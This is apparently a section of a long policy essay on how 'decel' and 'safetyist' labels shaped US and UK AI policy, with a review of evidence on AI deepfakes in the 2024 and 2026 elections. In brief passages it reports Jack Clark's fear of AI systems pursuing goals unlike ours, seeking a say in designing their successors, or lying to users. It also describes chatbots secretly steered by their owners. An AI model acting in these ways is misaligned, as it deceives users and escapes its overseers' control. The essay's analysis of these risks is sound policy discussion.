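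Techdirt's companion article attacking the op-ed, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, comes closer to the question of whether AI can change minds. It recalls Harris's line that, because of designers' decisions, "Two billion people will have thoughts that they didn't intend to have", and points out that he gave no evidence that designers can do this on purpose. The complaint is fair, because we don't intend most of our thoughts. A pizza advert on a bus makes thousands of people think about pizza without intending to. If Harris meant only that, his claim was trivial, but if he meant that designers can choose what people end up believing, he needed evidence.

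The article also borrows a point from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who said that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped Facebook sell advertising, because advertisers would love "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything". According to Techdirt, OpenAI's Sam Altman was benefiting in the same way from frightening talk about his products, which had included a worry about "large-scale disinformation". This gives us a reason to discount claims about persuasive AI from people who sell it, but not those from Harari, who wasn't selling a chatbot.

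The businessman Keith Teare made the most direct attack on worry about AI influence. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, which asked for a six-month pause in training advanced AI. Teare accused its writers of fearing that "less intelligent humans will be badly influenced by AI", and called that fear paternalistic and elitist.

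Teare would be right about anyone who thinks only other people are gullible, but people can be misled without being stupid. A doctor with forty patients to see may accept a false reference from a chatbot because she has no time to look it up. Teare's charge also fits a pause, which takes the decision away from users, better than it fits a disclosure rule.

### "Decel" and the OpenAI board

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and said little about why. The next day, Fortune (2023) reported that the cause was unclear, but that "one leading early theory" was that the firing was connected to tensions between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial power, and to a wider split between "accelerationists" and "doomers". Marc Andreessen spent the weekend posting the equivalent of "I told you so" in e/acc language, according to Lichtenberg (2023).

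Pirate Wires' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* described almost all of the board's members as "heavily influenced by a decel cult". On the other side, a source told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned had the "e/acc mindset". *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* was more sceptical of such stories, suggesting that people explained Altman's firing as a fight between two camps because the board hadn't given a satisfying reason for it.

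The number of employees who threatened to leave is poor evidence of what they believed about technology. An engineer might have signed the letter because she liked Altman, because she thought the board had behaved badly, or because her colleagues had signed. Some directors did support effective altruism, which makes it more plausible that they fired Altman on the movement's behalf but doesn't establish it.

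Whatever the cause, the "decel" charge was about caution over building powerful AI. Propaganda and persuasive chatbots had almost nothing to do with it.

### David Sacks against Anthropic

Clark, who had responded to accusations of fear-mongering over GPT-2 in 2019, later co-founded Anthropic and faced the same accusation in October 2025. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures there. He feared that AI systems would develop goals that differ from ours and might one day want a say in designing their successors. He also wanted the public to make companies share more information about public concerns, such as jobs, children's safety and AI systems that don't do what their makers intend.

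David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded in a post the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reported in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

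Sacks was attacking fear of uncontrollable AI and the laws he thought it produced, not worry about AI influence. Clark had barely mentioned influence, apart from asking how many people were having bad dreams about AI systems lying to them. Further down in the same issue of his newsletter, Clark did warn about influence. He described research in which chatbots approved of users' behaviour 50% more often than people did, and worried that this could harden people into more extreme positions.

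Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

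This is a good answer about SB 53, because the law can't burden startups that are exempt from it. It's a weaker answer about the "frenzy" of state regulation. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Sacks could argue that defeating the ban left other states free to pass laws without that exemption. Amodei replied that the ban offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

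He also had to answer a charge that Anthropic's models were unusually politically biased. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model at the time less biased than most major rivals. So while Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear, other critics worried about the influence of what its chatbot might be telling people.

### The 2026 quarrel over warnings and power

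The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks said a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said China would get ahead while American models waited for approval.

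Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for helping to turn the public against AI, and thought this was feeding opposition to new data centres. If one executive can influence public opinion that much, a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should worry Baker more than Amodei does. Amodei didn't think he had that much power. He blamed a "crisis of trust", and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

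On regulation, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn supported him by pointing out that San Francisco has strict rules for restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training an advanced model. If only five companies can afford to train one, a rule that drives out two of them matters a lot.

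### Why accelerationists say they organised

Accelerationists say they organised to stop a few people from controlling AI. The founders of e/acc made this argument in 2023, when they warned against giving their opponents control of the flow of information. In 2026, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

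Much of the dispute concerns open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and change the models. When Andreessen's firm, a16z, interviewed Sacks in November 2025, its summary in *David Sacks* (2025) called open source "America's secret weapon" and accused certain AI companies of following a "regulatory capture playbook".

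Their fear makes sense even if regulators don't want to ban open models. If a law required developers to stop their models from writing propaganda, a company that runs its chatbot on its own computers could close a propagandist's account. But a developer that had published its model's weights couldn't control copies on other people's machines, so the only safe way to comply might be to stop publishing weights.

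Open models also help against owner steering, because a user who suspects hidden instructions can run the model without them, though any slant from its training would remain. But open models make propaganda harder to stop, as the Middlebury researchers showed with GPT-2. People who worry about influence should therefore say which kind they mean before they take a position on open models.

In 2026, Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He also argued that open models are only a partial answer to concentrated power, because people still need expensive computers to train and run them.

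### What the labels do in an argument

Nobody in these episodes used "safetyist" or "decel" specifically against worry about AI influence. LeCun mocked the worry, Techdirt called it panic, and Teare called it elitist. The GPT-2 critics couldn't have called anyone a decel in the e/acc sense, since e/acc didn't exist yet. Direct uses elsewhere in this history are few. One is Mike Solana's note, which put "chatbots breaking up your marriage" under safetyism.

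These labels sort people into camps, sometimes very inaccurately. In his 2024 essay looking back on GPT-2, Clark wrote that "policy is a ratchet" and that governments rarely give back powers, and he urged extreme caution about granting any. His argument closely resembles Andreessen's slippery slope. A year later, Sacks accused Clark's company of using fear to win regulation. Someone who knew Clark only from that accusation would not expect him to be so wary of government power.

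Labels also make it easy to reject several claims by refuting one. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* discusses Altman on disinformation, Harari on culture and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone and has called for airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. It also quotes LeCun, who was responding to Yudkowsky when he said that "AI doomism" resembles "an apocalyptic religion". A reader who finds the airstrikes absurd may dismiss the concern about disinformation too. Harris and Raskin had invited this by citing a survey about extinction three times in a video that was also about AI's power over people's minds.

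In March 2025 OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety, which described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, objected. He said that the staged release was fully consistent with OpenAI's current methods, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it at the time. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

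A rough calculation shows why overwhelming evidence is too high a standard. Suppose that delaying a model costs its users $1 million in lost benefits, and that a wave of machine-written propaganda would do $50 million of damage. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that wave by more than two percentage points, because 2% of $50 million is $1 million. But if other developers will soon copy the model anyway, the delay might lower the chance by only half a point, which would prevent an expected $250,000 of damage at a cost of $1 million. OpenAI admitted in 2019 that others could reproduce GPT-2, so a critic could have accepted its fears and still opposed the delay.

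Opponents of the accelerationists also question the motives and funding of people who disagree with them. In his 2025 speech Clark said that people who think AI is just a tool "desperately want to believe" it, and warned his audience that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real". If doubt is only wishful thinking, there is no need to answer the doubters' arguments. He also said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a machine. Techdirt, on the other side, had similarly listed the donors behind the extinction survey and compared the researchers who ran it to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety.

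Some of them also shift the burden of proof the other way. The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for an immediate pause and, according to Techdirt, gave no evidence that advanced language models threatened humanity's existence. In 2025 the institute's Hamza Chaudhry called OpenAI's method of releasing models and learning from how people use them "reckless experimenting on the public". He may be right about models with dangerous abilities. But developers can discover some kinds of misuse only after people start using a model, so a developer that had to prove its model harmless first could never release it.

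## How did the accusation enter government policy?

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told political leaders and technology executives at a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Within six months of the speech, the British government, which had hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, had taken "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, and the Trump administration had ordered "misinformation" removed from federal guidance on AI risks.

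### Vance's speech in Paris

The best-known line is JD Vance's "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), it comes from a passage about electricity. Vance had just complained that allied countries were losing their factories and driving reliable power off their grids. He went on to say that power plants and chip factories would win the future instead. He didn't say whose hand-wringing he meant, and nothing in the passage concerns propaganda or persuasive chatbots.

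He came closer to the subject of influence when he criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but he thought stopping a predator was quite different from stopping an adult from reading "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". Like Andreessen, he objected to a remedy without arguing that false claims are harmless.

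Vance also used a milder version of the Bootlegger argument. He said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are "very often" those who already lead the market, so when a huge company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask who would benefit. That is a sensible question, and it doesn't assume an answer as an accusation would. But the pattern has exceptions. Sam Altman, who runs one of the biggest incumbents and attended the same summit, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

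Yet Vance worried about AI influence himself. Just before he discussed incumbents, he warned against letting AI fall to "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts". He recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and he promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He then accused foreign adversaries of using AI to rewrite history, censor speech and create propaganda, and said the administration would block such efforts.

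Vance also said that people can be trusted to take in information, form their own ideas and debate them, which is hard to reconcile with these warnings. If adults can tell that a post about vaccines is false, they can presumably tell that a picture of a black George Washington is false too, and Vance admitted that people laugh at it.

Vance's best reply would be that censorship differs from falsehood. Someone who reads a false claim can still look for the true one, but someone whose chatbot never mentions a massacre may not know there is anything to look for. That reply works for censorship and hidden bias, but not for foreign propaganda, which adds claims to a debate just as a domestic liar does. To treat foreign propaganda differently from domestic lies, Vance would have to argue that a foreign government has no right to take part secretly in American politics, even when its claims are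 true. Many people would agree, but they would then no longer be simply trusting the public to tell true claims from false ones.

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" regulation. Part of its case for deregulation was a worry about AI influence. It argued that strict rules would weaken American companies and leave room for China, which could then have more influence over what people can say.

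Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, replied at the summit that AI "has to be safe" and needs people's confidence, though she also promised to cut red tape. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, transparent and safe, but the United States refused. China's signature gives some support to the view that such declarations require nothing of the countries that sign them.

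### Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, to the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a new team on criminal misuse.

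Accounts differ on how much this change removed from the institute's work. In the announcement, Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on. But Fortune (2025) reported that the old institute's work had partly covered misinformation and bias. It also linked the new name to Vance's speech.

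If the institute had never done such work, Kyle's promise that it wouldn't was probably meant to reassure somebody, plausibly the Trump administration. But Vance's speech is unlikely to explain everything. Kyle announced the criminal misuse team and an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, three days after the speech, and he can hardly have arranged both in that time.

Kyle didn't mention persuasion, manipulation or misinformation in the announcement, the statement or a letter he sent to the chair of the Commons science committee. He did promise protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "democratic values". A foreign campaign to flood an election with fake posts could therefore still fall within the AI Security Institute's remit, but a chatbot that leans left or right probably doesn't. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments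 a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which could include almost any risk from it.

Critics thought the government was giving up on a real problem. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, objected to the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It saw this as a turn towards military and security uses of AI, which carry significant risks of their own.

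There is a decent argument for Kyle's decision even if bias is important. An agency that works with the Home Office and the military is a poor choice to judge whether a chatbot's politics are acceptable. In his letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce it. But he didn't say that any of them would test the leading companies' models, as the institute does.

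### "Misinformation" in the American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The section on free speech and American values directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to remove every mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies).

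The framework is voluntary guidance that organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Deleting a word from it doesn't forbid anything, so a company could still test its chatbot for false claims. The effect would be smaller and slower than a ban's. For example, an employee who uses the framework as a checklist would have one less reason to raise the subject with her manager.

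A supporter could say that "misinformation" is too vague for official guidance, and that companies will suppress unpopular opinions if a government agency calls them a risk. This is a good objection where opinions are concerned, but a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date is also spreading misinformation, and the date isn't political. The administration could have told NIST to limit the word to errors of that kind.

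Two items further down the same list, the plan directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". To do this, researchers would have to choose sensitive questions, decide what an accurate answer includes, and measure how far each model departs from it. They could use the same method on an American chatbot. The administration evidently believes that slanted answers, at least from Chinese models, can be measured and that measuring them is worth public money.

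The plan includes work on AI safety, so Goldman (2025) was too sweeping in writing, in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, that it left ethics and safety behind. According to the plan, technologists often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It calls for research on how to understand and control such systems, as well as for work on biosecurity. Officials who asked for this are unlikely to have regarded all AI safety as hand-wringing.

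### How the "woke AI" order defines neutrality

On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. Its premise is that Americans will rely on AI to learn things and follow the news, so biases built into a model can distort what they are told. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures.

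Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

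Suppose a housing agency wants a chatbot to summarise research on mortgages, and three companies offer one. The first company has secretly told its chatbot to stress racial discrimination by lenders, so it fails. The second has given its chatbot the same instruction but discloses this to users. It has a good case for passing, because the order lets companies meet the rule on ideological judgments by disclosing their standing instructions, though a strict official could still reject the chatbot as partisan. The third company has given no such instruction, but its chatbot stresses discrimination anyway because of the text it was trained on. The ban on intentional bias doesn't cover that company, even though the agency's staff would read much the same summaries.

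This rule mostly targets hidden steering by an AI's owner, and it is fairly sensible. It resembles the disclosure rule that Andreessen's arguments about censorship did not undermine, because a company can comply without changing any answers. Although the administration had mocked hand-wringing about safety, with this rule it wrote a precaution against AI influence.

The definition is seriously flawed because it names only one side's dogma. The order also doesn't define "ideological" or "partisan", though it defines "agency" and "LLM". Its opening section lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. If a user asked a chatbot why two groups have different mortgage rates, it might reasonably mention both ideas, along with evidence against them, and its maker couldn't be sure that an official would call the answer neutral.

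In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the principle more even-handed. Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired questions on political topics.

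Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it exempts national security systems.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents Trump's order as protecting "Americans" from biased output. The order directly protects only people who use the models that agencies buy. Someone using a chatbot at home benefits only if the company makes the same changes for everybody. Trump accepts this limit in the order, which states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold to the public.

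Supporters can fairly say that any customer may choose what to buy, and that it would be foolish for the government to pay for a chatbot that secretly slants what government staff read. But the penalties create a risk. If a company doesn't correct a violation in reasonable time, an agency can cancel the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. If an official complained that a chatbot's answer about transgender athletes was ideological, the company could argue, but it might find it cheaper to change the answer, and cheaper still to change it for all its customers than to maintain two versions. The government would then have gained some influence over what the public reads through a rule against hidden influence.

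### The White House changes course in 2026

For most of its first year, the administration treated talk of safety as a euphemism for censorship or a company's attempt to shut out competitors, according to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*. That changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, had left his post as AI czar in March. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's May 2026 round-up *AI*, wrote that Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus" and that the administration had "pulled a 180".

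The Trump administration drafted an order asking companies to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release. Sharing would have been voluntary, with no licences or penalties. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sacks relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, and the White House called off the signing. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to weaken America's position against China.

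Trump signed a version of the executive order in early June. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) says it set up a voluntary review of models for national security risks before release. Agencies would have up to 30 days to test the models' cybersecurity, according to the Greek news site insider.gr (*Εκτελεστικό διάταγμα Τραμπ για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). The reports describe no test of whether a model could change people's opinions.

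Some of Trump's supporters were soon unhappy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech, said in mid-June that there had been a "vibe shift" and that the priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". In comments that R Street published as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he also worried about how the government might treat "politically unfavored actors". Later that month, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation now considered Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

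Thierer was talking about regulation in general, but his concern matters for AI influence too. A government that can punish AI companies it dislikes can also pressure them over what their chatbots say, whether or not any rule mentions speech.

### A "decel president"?

The charge comes from a 404 Media headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. The headline mocks the accelerationists, who 404 Media thought had thoroughly sabotaged their own cause.

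Whether 404 Media was fair to call Trump a decel depends on the meaning of the word. Beff Jezos thought that slowing technology and seeking control over it were the same goal, and by that definition an improvised crackdown on AI companies counts. In the ordinary sense, a decel wants AI to advance more slowly, and Trump has said the opposite. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for the sake of safety. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea, and that he and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. Trump was therefore making the accelerationists' accusation himself a few months after his June order.

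On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The same day, Trump ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

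The accord addresses security risks rather than influence. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended. They don't mention persuasion, propaganda or political bias. The companies agreed to monitor "areas like" the ones named, so a company could add persuasion, but none has promised to.

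The companies also promised controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". That is a reasonable goal if the fear is that a model will slip out of its maker's control, but it does not help against owner steering. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction to play down a lawsuit against its owner is behaving as intended, so an auditor could find every control working and have no reason to object. The main federal safeguard against that kind of influence, which Vance warned about in Paris, is still the purchasing order of July 2025, and it covers only what the government buys.

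## Did earlier warnings about AI and elections come true?

Warnings about the 2024 elections mostly didn't come true, which is the best evidence that worry about AI influence can be excessive. Prominent people had predicted that AI-made lies would overwhelm that year's elections. Researchers who looked for AI fakes found surprisingly few, and nobody has shown that they changed a national result. AI-made campaign ads became common in the American midterms of November 2026, and their effect is still unknown.

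Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI propaganda. By counting fake pictures, we can't learn much about whether owners steer their AI systems, or whether AI is slowly changing how people write and think.

### What people predicted for 2024

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reported that other commentators expected a "disinformation nightmare", but expressed some doubt because the nightmare hadn't arrived a year after ChatGPT's release.

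*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects more examples, including a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. So people who understood the technology were worried too, not only politicians and journalists who didn't.

Some of these forecasts were much harder to prove wrong than others. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the worried side in Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024). He wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the election, but that nobody knew how much. That forecast would be correct if AI misinformation changed a single vote. People would have noticed an effect comparable to an atomic bomb, and nobody did.

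### What researchers counted

Before the British general election in July 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked at 112 national elections. It found AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or about one in six, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. The rate among finished elections was probably higher, because the 112 included some that hadn't happened yet.

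After the vote, the Turing researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. According to their final report, which Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reviews, the American presidential election had "far higher" but still moderate volumes. The news site DIGIT reported that the American cases included bot farms posing as voters. The researchers found no measurable effect on the result of any of these elections.

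The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that there was little AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes mostly agreed with them already.

Meta reported that less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections was AI-generated. A company has an obvious interest in publishing a low number about itself, but groups without that interest got similar results. Simon and Altay gathered these figures:

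| Where | Material | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation found by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

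All of these figures count items rather than viewers. If fact-checkers rated 10,000 false posts and AI had produced 90 of them, AI's share of the posts would be under 1%. But if each AI post had twenty times as many viewers as each of the others, AI would account for about 15% of the views. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and they can't always tell that AI was involved. Still, these groups used different methods in different countries, so it's unlikely that they all missed a large amount of AI content.

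Meta's count will be hard to repeat for the 2026 midterms. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that Meta and X label some AI content but have scrapped professional fact-checking.

### The 78 deepfakes

The most detailed study of individual cases is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, judged whether each was meant to deceive people, and estimated what content similar to the deceptive cases would have cost without AI.

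In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. Making the other 39 without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars each at most, to hire a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

The "not deceptive" category includes chatbots that gave voters wrong answers by mistake, so the uses in it weren't necessarily harmless. The cost estimates also leave out the advantage of not needing accomplices. In the best-known American fake, a phone call used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters, and the man responsible was fined $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly say he could have hired an impersonator instead, but an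 impersonator would have known what he recorded and might have told a journalist.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 78 is surprisingly low and that the database may be missing many entries. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133.

### Why did so little happen?

Simon and Altay had expected this. In 2023, they and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown because demand limits misinformation more than supply does, falsehoods are already easy to produce, and personalised messages reach few people.

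The demand argument is that people who want to read that an election was stolen can already find more articles than they have time for, so another million won't make them read more or reach people who aren't looking for them. The Turing Institute's finding that deepfakes mostly reached people who agreed with them supports this. So does a review cited by Simon and Altay, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated in a small group strongly motivated to seek it out.

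The claim that lies were already easy to produce without AI held up well in 2024. The News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down video or an old photograph with a new caption, seven times as often as AI content. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, add that many of the most influential images and clips of the year showed real events.

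The evidence on personalised messages is harder to interpret, because hardly anybody sent them. A report after the 2024 election by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails. We therefore can't tell from that election what would have happened if campaigns had used AI to tailor messages to each voter.

Simon and Altay's best argument is that political advertising in general has little effect. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found minimal effects. If professionals with millions of dollars persuade so few people, a fake video from an unknown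 account is unlikely to do better. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because voters take part in a conversation instead of scrolling past it as they can with an ad.

Slovakia is the hardest case for Simon and Altay. Two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay point to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling as more likely causes of the result. They may well be right, but a single election isn't enough to isolate the recording's effect.

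Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, we would see traces of it, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. This argument applies only to large effects, because a fake that moved 0.3% of voters could decide a close race and still be lost in ordinary polling error. They accept this, and say that current evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

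*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. It found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The fact-checking site PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that similarly found campaigns were wary of AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. If campaigns held back out of caution, the calm of 2024 could end as soon as they stopped being cautious.

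### The midterms of 2026

Political advertisers stopped being cautious about AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that its researchers had found 33 AI-made political ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September they had found 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, and 69% of the 164 had no AI disclaimer. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and having staff watch for AI visuals.

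Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that researchers' estimate of this spending reached at least $187 million after the election on 3 November, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. The researchers think their totals are too low because AI use in ads can go undetected.

Many of these ads were misleading. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another, in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico reading his old tweets aloud and adding comments he never made. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes both ads and reports an ad maker's estimate that AI can produce a scene for about $200,000 that once cost $2 million to film. So the argument that fakes were already cheap applies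 only to crude ones, not to film-quality video.

KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) relies on the opinions of strategists and a few voters for the claim in its headline. One strategist thought the ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone, and a programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details.

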